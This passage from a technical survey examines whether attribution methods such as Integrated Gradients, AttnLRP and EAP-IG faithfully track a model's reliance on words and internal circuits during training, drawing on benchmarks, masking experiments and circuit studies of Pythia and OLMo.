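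One check of whether the masked texts had become familiar to the model compared its internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only models fine-tuned with masks passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the texts are familiar, because this kind of statistical test can only reject that hypothesis.

They then measured the faithfulness of nine attribution methods. These are the areas between the curves for RoBERTa-base on film review sentences (SST-2) and on artificial stories with questions (bAbI-2), in percentage points:

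| Attribution method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| IG, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient×input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient×input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

The methods that use masking have an advantage because the test also masks tokens, and beam search searches for the masking order that gives the best score. Their scores are best seen as estimates of how high a score is possible. Signed IG scored as high as single-token masking on the stories, but only about 60% as high on the reviews.

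Signed gradient×input scores did worse on the reviews than choosing tokens at random, and absolute gradient×input scores were the least faithful of the absolute methods. Dhayalkar's drift curves for SST-2 also used absolute gradient×input scores. Dhayalkar's models were different, but this result is one more reason to doubt that the curves tracked reliance.

The choice between retraining and masking can also change which method looks best. In the recursive retraining test on bAbI-2, absolute IG had a normalised score of 42.0, below gradient×input at 48.1 and plain gradients at 57.8. In the masked model, IG scored 98.3 and gradients 96.3, too close to separate, and gradient×input came last with 92.0. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar caution that the comparison is imperfect, partly because the models differ.

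Their approach requires planning before fine-tuning. A developer who has already fine-tuned a classifier without masks can't apply it to the saved checkpoints, and fine-tuning again with masks produces a different series of checkpoints. Even in a run with masks, the earliest checkpoints have been trained on few heavily masked texts, so each one has to be tested separately.

### Steerling-8B and the mask as baseline

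The company Guide Labs applied the same idea to pretraining in Steerling-8B (August 2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in masked tokens. When it later trained the model to follow instructions, it masked the user's prompt as well as the response, so that prompts with words removed would still resemble the training data. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, chose the mask as IG's baseline for it.

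Their two conditions for faithfulness also apply here. Agreement requires the IG scores to predict how much the logit changes when a token is masked, and validity requires the model to have been trained on inputs masked this way.

Masking whole tokens is probably valid for Steerling-8B, because in training each position contains either a token or a mask. The case for IG is weaker, because its path from the mask to the token passes through mixtures of the two embeddings, which never occur in training. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its endpoints. As the earlier example with "Steven" and "Spielberg" showed, the points in between can change IG's scores without changing the effect of any deletion.

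The paper's formula doesn't specify whether the tokens move along the path separately or together, and whether the scores meet the agreement condition depends on this. If one token moves while the others stay in place, its score equals the effect of masking it, apart from integration error. Agreement for single tokens is then almost automatic, but running the model once on the masked text would give the same number with less computation. If all the tokens move together, as in standard IG, the scores may not match the effects of masking single tokens.

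The paper defines four interpretability metrics and reports them before and after the later stages of training. All four concern the module that represents concepts inside the model, and none compares IG scores with the effects of masking input tokens. The paper therefore justifies its input attributions by how the model was built, without testing them empirically. One test would be to mask each prompt token in turn and compare the change in the logit with the token's IG score.

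### Changing a concept instead of removing a word

Even a familiar mask only shows what happens when a word is missing, and the concept of interest may not be tied to any particular word. "We waited an hour for the bill" criticises a restaurant's service without containing "service" or "bad", and no single deletion turns it into praise. To measure how service affects the predicted rating, someone has to rewrite the sentence so that the service is good and everything else stays the same.

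In 2022, Abraham and colleagues created CEBaB, a benchmark of such rewrites. Its 15,089 texts consist of 2,299 original restaurant reviews and versions that people edited to change the description of the food, service, noise or ambiance. An editor might be asked to change the opinion of the food from negative to positive, or to remove any opinion of the service. Five people then labelled each text for all four concepts and rated it overall from one to five stars.

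Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, use these pairs to measure the effect of a concept on a model N:

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

The output is a list of five scores, one for each star rating. An explanation method has to predict how these scores change when the review is edited, without seeing the edited version. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and measured changes. The benchmark calculates this distance in three ways, comparing both size and direction, only direction, or only size.

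As a simplified example, suppose a model outputs a single number, predicting 3.8 stars for a review that praises the food and 2.1 stars after an editor turns the praise into criticism. The effect of the edit is −1.7 stars, so an explanation that predicts −1.2 has an error of 0.5.

The measurement is reliable only if the edit changes just the intended concept. An editor who makes the food sound bad may also write a longer or angrier sentence, and the model may react to the length or tone. Wu and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute for the edited review, a different real review with the same labels for the other three concepts. Such reviews differ from the original in many more ways than an edited one does, and explanation methods trained on them predicted the measured effects less well than methods trained on human edits. Part of this difference may arise because the benchmark also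 uses human edits, so methods trained on them learn how these editors write.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests the explanations that language models write for their own answers. It estimates the effect of each concept in a question by removing the concept from medical questions in MedQA, and by removing or replacing it in questions from BBQ, a dataset about social bias. The paper allows for similar concepts pushing answers in different directions, since a person's gender might make an answer more likely in one question and less likely in another. Averaging signed effects over many questions could therefore hide real reliance, as could averaging signed IG scores.

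*LIBERTy* (2026) generates its texts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how concepts and random factors produce each text. The language model that writes the texts has no randomness in its output, so the researchers can change one concept, keep the random factors fixed and generate the text again, instead of asking a person to imagine the changed version. They judge explanations of single predictions by effects on single texts, and explanations of a model's general behaviour by average effects. If the equations make one concept affect another, changing the first can also change the second, so the measured effect may include both.

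These benchmarks score concepts, but IG scores words. Using the edited text as IG's baseline is one way to connect them, provided the tokens of the two versions line up. By completeness, the scores then add up to F(original) − F(edited), which is the concept's effect with the sign reversed. Tokens the edit didn't change get zero because they match the baseline. If the edit changed only one token, IG just returns the measured effect. If it changed several, IG also divides the effect among them.

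### Passing IG through one concept

A prediction can depend on several concepts at once, and ordinary IG doesn't separate them. In "the music was too loud and the decorations were tasteless, but they had friendly waiters and delicious pasta", IG gives "friendly" a score for the overall rating. It doesn't show whether the word contributes through the concept of service or through another concept.

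Wu and colleagues separate the concepts with a Causal Proxy Model, a copy of the original model that they train further. In the version that works with IG, training goes as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of the copy's internal activations for each concept. For BERT, this is a slice of 192 numbers in the tenth layer.
2. Train the copy to give the same outputs as the original model on ordinary reviews.
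3. Take a review and a version of it in which one concept has changed, for example from good to bad service.
4. Run the copy on the unedited review, but replace its service slice with the slice from some other review that describes bad service.
5. Train the copy to give the output that the original model gives for the edited review.

The copy receives information about the change in service only through the replaced slice, so it has to learn to keep the relevant information there. Wu and colleagues then compute attributions for service by applying IG and counting only the gradients that pass through the service slice.

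In the restaurant sentence, the noise slice gave "loud" the strongest negative score. The service slice gave "friendly" and "waiter" the strongest positive scores, but also wrongly highlighted "delicious". The same calculation didn't separate the concepts in the ordinary fine-tuned model, or in a copy that had only learned to predict each concept's label from its slice, without the replacements in steps 3 to 5.

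This is a single example, and readers can judge it only by whether the highlighted words look right. Wu and colleagues tested how well the copies predict concept effects. For BERT, the error was 0.45 with training on human edits, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. That test doesn't cover the word scores. To test those, one could change "friendly" to "rude" and check whether the output changes mainly through the service slice.

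The attributions also explain the copy, which may use words differently from the original. Applying the method to a series of checkpoints would require a new copy for each one, and differences between the copies would add to the drift.

### Attacks built from attributions

In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues used IG to predict which edits would make a system fail, and then made those edits. For a system that answers questions about images, IG gave high scores to generic words like "what", "many" and "how", and often gave low scores to nouns. In the first test, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, although most of them presumably no longer made sense.

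In another attack, they put a meaningless phrase in front of every question. Three of the phrases consisted of words that IG had marked as important, and three control phrases did not:

| Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8 |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3 |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7 |
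| None | 61.1 |

Combining the three attacks lowered accuracy to 19%, and combining the three controls lowered it to 46.9%. About a third of the attacks' 42-point drop may come from adding any phrase. The controls were also shorter on average, which could make them less disruptive. But the attack "in not many words" and the control "answer this for me" both have four words, and the attack lowered accuracy by 17 points more. This suggests the attributions did help find words with a strong effect, although six hand-written phrases are a small sample.

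They had similar success with a system that answers questions about tables, where such phrases lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. These systems are old, but the attacks support the claim that IG scores, summarised over many questions, identified words that strongly affected the systems' answers. The attacks don't show that the score of a particular word in a particular question matches the effect of deleting it.

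### Hearts, overlap and measured dependence

In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the case-by-case question on heart ultrasound and got a much less encouraging answer. The two models they examined, a transformer called VideoMAE and a convolutional network called R(2+1)D, estimate ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Researchers usually judge attributions for such models by how much they overlap with an expert's tracing of the ventricle.

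To measure the models' dependence on the ventricle, Han and Kim replaced it with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. They did the same to a control region of equal area and took the difference:

dependence = |change after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control region|

They repeated the random replacements in two independent batches. The reliability of the results was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would mean no measurement noise, so noise explains little of what they found:

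| | VideoMAE | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% |
| AUC for predicting dependence from overlap | 0.515 | 0.666 |

The AUC is the chance that a case with strong dependence has a higher overlap than a case with weak dependence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For VideoMAE, the overlap was practically no help in telling whether the model had used the ventricle in a given case. For R(2+1)D, it helped modestly, with an AUC of 0.696 on ultrasounds of children.

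The difference between the models may come partly from the attribution method, because Han and Kim used Chefer relevance, which combines attention with gradients, for VideoMAE, but Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D. They didn't test IG. They also report that the AUC varied far less than the overlap across three VideoMAE models with different seeds. But all three AUCs were close to 0.51, and an uninformative measure would stay near 0.5 with any seed.

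The result depended heavily on how Han and Kim replaced the ventricle. An expert had traced it in only two of the 32 frames of each clip. When they replaced it in just those two frames, VideoMAE's prediction changed no more than when they replaced the control region. Because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, this didn't establish that the model ignored it. Deleting one occurrence of a name that appears five times in a review poses the same problem, because the model can still use the other four.

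Han and Kim also object that removing features in order of their attribution means evaluating the ranking by first assuming it is meaningful. This objection is too strong, since a meaningless ranking would do no better than random removal. But such tests mostly examine words with high attribution scores. Choosing some words independently of the scores, as Han and Kim did with the ventricle, can reveal reliance that the scores don't show.

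### A test for several checkpoints

The following procedure tests IG against deletion effects while a text classifier trains. It uses eight checkpoints and 300 held-out reviews of about 20 words:

1. Fix the explained output, the IG settings and the reviews for all checkpoints. Include reviews with rare names or other features of interest.
2. Choose two kinds of edit in advance, such as masking a word and replacing it with a neutral one. At each checkpoint, check that the model does at least as well on fully masked reviews as guessing the most common class. If it doesn't, give less weight to the masking results.
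3. Compute a signed IG score a for every word, then remove each word in turn and record its effect d. If a word occurs more than once, also remove all its occurrences together and compare the effect with the sum of their scores.
4. For each review, calculate the correlation between a and d and the average size of a − d. The correlation shows whether IG ranks the words correctly, and the average difference shows whether the scores have the right size.
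5. Remove the four words with the highest IG scores together. As a control, remove ten random groups of four other words, matched as far as possible for word class and number of tokens, and average the results.
6. Remove the four words with the largest single effects to estimate how large the effect of a group can be.
7. For a sample of reviews, change the concept itself and measure the effect, to catch reliance that no single word carries.
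8. Repeat everything on at least five training runs with different seeds.

The estimate from step 6 matters because the effect of random words can also change during training. Suppose the measured effects are:

| Words removed | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top four by IG | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Four random words | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Four with the largest single effects | 2.1 | 2.0 |

IG's attributions are about as faithful at epoch 3 as at epoch 1. IG's lead over random words falls from 1.3 to 0.5, but the largest lead one could expect also falls, from 1.6 to 0.6, so IG achieves 81% of it at epoch 1 and 83% at epoch 3. The drop in both leads suggests that the model has started to spread its reliance over more words.

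The number of reviews depends on how small a change one wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding an average change of δ between two checkpoints at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about:

n = 7.84 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the change across reviews, which a pilot with 50 reviews can estimate. If σ is 0.3 for the correlation from step 4, detecting an average change of 0.05 takes 282 reviews. The units in this calculation are reviews rather than words because effects within one review are related.

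Steps 3 to 6 take 33 runs of the model per review when no word repeats. For one kind of edit and one seed, that makes 9,900 runs per checkpoint and 79,200 for all eight. For texts this short, this still takes less computation than IG with 50 steps.

The final comparison correlates the change in each word's IG score from one checkpoint to the next with the change in its deletion effect. IG can rank words well at every checkpoint and still fail this test. If "brilliant" always matters far more than "the", the scores and effects will correlate at each checkpoint, even if the smaller changes in the score of "brilliant" are unrelated to changes in how much the model relies on it.

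## Following attributions through the training of language models

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* follows word attributions through the later training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to see how a model learns to make fewer mistakes. Their prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of requests with easily checked instructions, such as writing a travel itinerary without commas. They proceeded as follows:

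1. Collect prompts on which the checkpoint from step 1,000 of supervised training broke an instruction.
2. In each response, find the first wrong token, for example a comma.
3. Find an alternative token, for example "and", that would have put the response back on track. Keep the case only if the wrong token's logit was higher by more than 1.
4. Explain the difference between the two logits, on the same text, at this checkpoint and at later ones.

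A positive score means a word pushes the model towards the wrong token, and a negative score means it pushes towards the alternative. The two tokens stay the same throughout, so the explained output does too. The scores depend somewhat on the choice of alternative. When the researchers tried other alternatives for 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same.

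The third step excludes most failures. For smaller Qwen3 models, it left only 20.8% of the IFEval failures, mainly because the researchers often found no alternative that rescued the response.

### AttnLRP as a modified gradient×input

The attributions come from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. It passes the logit difference Δℓ back through the layers to the words. In practice, AttnLRP is gradient×input with a modified gradient, so it needs no more passes through the model than ordinary gradient×input.

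*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes such modifications for a related method, RelP. One replaces the slope of a curved function with the function's value divided by its input. In the earlier saturation example with k = 5, this raises the score from 0.034 to 0.993, which equals the deletion effect.

RelP also halves the gradient at products. For 2 × 3 = 6, ordinary gradient×input attributes 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. With the gradient halved, each factor gets 3, which gives the correct total of 6.

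Strict layer-wise relevance propagation requires the scores at every layer to add up to the explained output. AttnLRP relaxes this requirement, so its scores may not add up exactly to Δℓ.

### Where the scores moved

The researchers divided each text into three segments: the instruction, which contains the constraint, such as the ban on commas; the query, which describes the task; and the answer, which is what the model has written so far.

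The average logit difference fell steadily during training, so the model came to prefer the wrong tokens less. The scores fell as well:

- The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mostly in the query and the answer. This is only about 2% of the 43,000 steps of supervised training.
- A second drop came between steps 8,000 and 10,000, again mostly in the query and the answer.
- The instruction's scores fell more steadily.
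- Training on preferences made the scores in all three segments more negative.
- Reinforcement learning changed them less. The paper suggests that supervised training had already corrected many of the failures, and that reinforcement learning mainly targeted multi-step reasoning.

The two large drops coincided with drops in the logit difference. The paper takes the early change as a sign that the model became more attentive to the task and relied less on continuing its own answer. More generally, it proposes using attributions to tell whether training has changed a model's reasoning or only its surface behaviour.

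### Masking the top tokens

The paper also reports an intervention. For 60 failures from four benchmarks, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Cases in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, an older variant | 2.0 | 100% |
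| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Masking about two tokens was therefore enough on average, and AttnLRP found influential tokens faster than the plain gradient did. The test didn't include IG.

The test doesn't include a control that masks other tokens. Masking random tokens would be a weak control for the agent tasks among the four benchmarks. Their prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, so masking two at random would hardly ever change the prediction. Masking the last few words before the prediction would be a stricter control, since the next token often depends heavily on them. The test also counts a case as fixed when the prediction changes, even if the new prediction is wrong. For example, masking "halls" in "the land of thy golden halls" counts as a fix if it makes the model write a full stop instead of a comma.

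The 60 failures appear to come from Qwen3 models, and the paper reports no masking at any Olmo checkpoint. The test is good evidence that AttnLRP can find words that matter to a single prediction, but it leaves untested whether changes in AttnLRP's scores during training match changes in the model's reliance on words.

### How much of the match is automatic

Some of the fall in the logit difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept cases in which the model at step 1,000 clearly preferred the wrong token, and some of these preferences will have been peculiar to that checkpoint. Suppose the logit difference averages −2 over all prompts at both step 1,000 and step 2,000, and its correlation between the two checkpoints is 0.8. If the selected cases average 2 at step 1,000, we should expect them to average −2 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.2 at step 2,000, a fall of 0.8 without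 any improvement in the model.

This effect is strongest in the first comparison after the selection, where the paper also found the largest change. It explains the drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000 less well. Tracking the same token pairs on prompts that the model got right at step 1,000 would help measure the selection effect. If selection is the main cause, the logit differences on those prompts should worsen, while real learning should improve them or leave them about the same.

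The scores also have to follow the logit difference Δℓ to some extent, because they explain it. If they added up to Δℓ exactly, their total would fall by 3 whenever Δℓ did, whatever the model had learned, and we could learn something new only from how the total was divided among the segments.

For AttnLRP, this link is looser because the method doesn't conserve the total exactly and because special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text, often receive very large scores. These tokens don't belong to the instruction, the query or the answer, so a fall in the scores of those three segments could partly be a shift to the special tokens.

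The third reason is normalisation. When comparing model sizes, the researchers divided the scores by the largest absolute score among the ordinary tokens, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did the same for the checkpoints. Suppose two words have scores of 3 and −1, and both scores later halve. The logit difference falls from 2 to 1, but the normalised scores are 1 and −0.33 both times. Normalisation removes a uniform shrinkage but not a change of sign, so the total should still tend to become negative when the model switches to the right token.

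The comparison of model sizes illustrates the problem. When larger Qwen3 models corrected a failure of the smallest one, all three segments had negative scores in the larger models. When the failure remained, the scores were nearly the same at every size. The paper presents this as evidence of genuine improvement. But Δℓ becomes negative whenever a failure is corrected, so we should expect negative scores overall, and it is unsurprising that scores barely change when the models still prefer the wrong token. A more informative comparison would use cases with equal changes in Δℓ and check whether the segments still differ.

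### Removing the instruction

Even a correct division among the segments leaves open whether the model learned to follow the instruction. It may simply have come to use fewer commas in this kind of text. The way to find out is to run every checkpoint on the same text with and without the instruction. These logit differences for a comma over "and" are invented:

| | Step 1,000 | Final checkpoint |
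|---|---|---|
| With the ban on commas | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Without the ban, model A | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Without the ban, model B | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Both models correct the mistake, and their logit differences are identical when the ban is present. In model A, the effect of the ban grows from −0.5 to −3.4, so the model has learned to follow it. In model B, the effect stays at −0.5, and the model has only become less likely to produce commas, with or without the ban.

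In model B, most of the change in the scores would probably fall on the query and the answer, as it did in Olmo. Since the instruction's scores also fell, Olmo may well have changed in both ways. The study shows that the wrong tokens lost their advantage on these prompts and that AttnLRP assigns most of the loss to the query and the answer, but it doesn't show that the model came to rely more on the instructions. Testing that by removing the instructions would take one extra run per prompt and checkpoint, which is less computation than the attributions require.

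### Attribution to parts of the model

Attributions can score the parts of a network instead of the words. In a transformer, the usual parts are attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token position separately. Each part adds its output to a running total that all later layers read, so any part can affect any later one. A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

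The direct way to find a circuit is activation patching, which needs two inputs. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use pairs like these:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The first should continue with "Mary" and the second with "John". To test an attention head, one runs the model on the clean sentence but replaces the head's output with its output on the corrupted sentence. The head's effect is the resulting change in the logit difference between the two names. Like deleting a word, this is an intervention, but it is made inside the model. It takes a separate run for each head or MLP block, and the models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 of these.

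Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each part's output by the gradient of the result with respect to that output. Like gradient×input, it fails where the gradient is close to zero. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points, as IG does:

score of part c ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/m) × Σⱼ ∂L(z′ + (j/m)(z − z′))/∂a_c, for j = 0, …, m − 1

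Here a and a′ are the part's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, z and z′ are the embeddings of the two inputs, and L is the measure of performance. Li and Subramani use m = 5. The same approach can also score connections between parts.

EAP-IG is still an approximation, even with many steps, because its path is a straight line between the embeddings, while the part's output may change along a curve. Suppose the input goes from x = 0 (corrupted) to x = 1 (clean), the part's output is a = x², and the result is L = a². Patching lowers L from 1 to 0. EAP uses the slope at the clean input, 2a = 2, and predicts a drop of 2. EAP-IG averages the slope, 2x², along the path and predicts a drop of ⅔. If the part's output were simply x, EAP-IG would predict the drop of 1 exactly.

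Tigges and colleagues compensate for this by testing the circuit as a whole. They add the highest-scoring connections until the circuit reaches at least 80% of the full model's performance, while every connection outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted input. This intervention supports the circuit but does not verify the individual scores.

### The same algorithm in different heads

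Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with 154 checkpoints per model over 300 billion tokens of training. They tested behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. The four tasks were naming the right person in sentences like the one about John and Mary, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

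Models of different sizes generally learned these tasks and developed the relevant heads after similar amounts of text. Most models developed induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, soon after 2 billion tokens, and learned to choose later years right afterwards. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models learned the task with the two names.

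The heads then changed while performance stayed about the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in another layer began performing it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained model solves the task with the two names:

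1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

At each checkpoint they tested, they identified the heads filling these roles. They then used path patching, which changes what one part of the model sends to another while leaving other routes unchanged. For each step, they divided the effect of disabling the relevant heads by the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step.

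The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These results come from interventions at many checkpoints, so they are strong evidence that the three steps persist while the heads that carry them out change.

It covers only one simple task, though, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may behave differently. They also tested for an algorithm they already knew from the end of training. Where the known heads explain 60% of a step, something else accounts for the other 40%, which could change without affecting the result much.

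They also measured how much the circuits overlapped between checkpoints, dividing the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts in the two circuits combined. Larger models had more stable circuits, but the circuit for "he" and "she" changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size also fluctuated, which by itself lowers the overlap. If a circuit grows from 50 parts to 100 and keeps all the original ones, the overlap is only 0.5.

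### Circuits during fine-tuning

A model's circuits might change more when it learns a new skill. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. For example, accuracy at adding and subtracting numbers within 200 rose from 24.9% to about 90% with the better settings. The researchers used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of connections before fine-tuning and at each of ten checkpoints.

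Between neighbouring checkpoints, the connections changed two to three times as fast as the parts, and both changed less as training went on. This also held for full fine-tuning, for methods that train only a few added parameters, and for three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing parts.

That may be right, but the definitions make this result more likely. A part with many connections stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one of them. If a circuit has 10 parts and 30 connections, 6 of the connections can change while all 10 parts stay. A falling learning rate could also make the changes shrink over time.

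Wang and colleagues checked how much the circuit depends on the examples by altering 10% to 90% of them. Circuits from trained models overlapped more with the originals than circuits from random models did. The same measurement could serve as a floor for the changes between checkpoints, but they don't use it that way. They also don't report how the changes in the circuit compare across seeds.

They gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections had changed most and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on numbers within 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. This suggests that the changed connections point to layers that matter for learning the task. However, the chosen layers also had their own learning rates, and the paper doesn't specify whether the random layers got the same ones.

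### Circuits that serve every task

The parts of a circuit may be stable simply because the model uses them for everything. Li and Subramani tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest EAP-IG scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these selections. They did the same for single neurons inside the MLP blocks:

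| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were very consistent across examples, but disabling the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. The neurons were much more specific to their task, but few recurred across examples.

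The choice of attribution method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A study of checkpoints therefore has to use one method throughout, and its conclusions may not hold for another method.

Overlap between checkpoints should also be compared with overlap between tasks. If a task's circuits at two checkpoints have an overlap of 0.60, and the circuits of unrelated tasks at one checkpoint have an overlap of 0.56, very little of that stability is specific to the task. The circuits in Tigges and colleagues' study may be less affected, because the researchers selected connections and tested the whole circuit, but they didn't compare overlap between tasks. Their path-patching results don't depend on this comparison.

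Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training. Here they counted only parts that appeared in at least 95% of the examples. These parts made up 44% to 67% of an average selection in the first 32 billion tokens, depending on the task, and the share then declined. On most tasks, the model was still close to guessing when the share was highest, so a circuit can be consistent before the model can do the task.

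The task with the two names also shows a late change. Until the end of the main training stage, disabling a larger version of its circuit removed 50% to 70% of the model's accuracy, beyond the loss from disabling random parts. After a final stage of training on selected data, it removed only 9% to 13%. This suggests that a circuit found before a change of training data may not be a good guide to the model afterwards. It doesn't contradict the finding of a stable algorithm in Pythia, because the model and the measure are different.

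### Words, parts and algorithms

Stability can therefore mean that the same words get the scores, that the same parts do the work, or that the model follows the same steps. Each can change without the others:

| Change during training | Word scores | Parts | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head takes over another's function | Same | Different | Same |
| A head that copied "Steven" now copies "Spielberg" | Different | Same | Same |
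| A unit that needed either word now needs both | Same | Same | Different |

The first case resembles what happened in Pythia. If the new head does exactly what the old one did, the model computes the same function, and IG, which is implementation-invariant, assigns the same scores to the words. Stable word scores are therefore not evidence that the model's internals have stayed the same.

In the second case, an analysis of heads would show a stable circuit even though the model now relies on a different word. The steps have stayed the same if we describe them as "copy a director's name", but not if we describe them as "copy the first name".

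In the third case, the earlier model, IG gave each word a score of ½ throughout training, while the effect of deleting one of them rose from 0 to 1. Deleting a word would reveal this change, but neither the word scores nor a list of active parts would.

The Olmo study examined only words, and the three circuit studies examined only the inside of the model, so their results can't confirm or contradict each other. A combined study could use the sentences about John and Mary, because swapping one name directly measures the model's reliance on it. It could start at the point in Pythia's training where the name-mover head stopped working. If the effect of swapping the name stays the same there but the name's IG score jumps, the score reflects a change that doesn't matter for this swap, perhaps one at embeddings that correspond to no real word.
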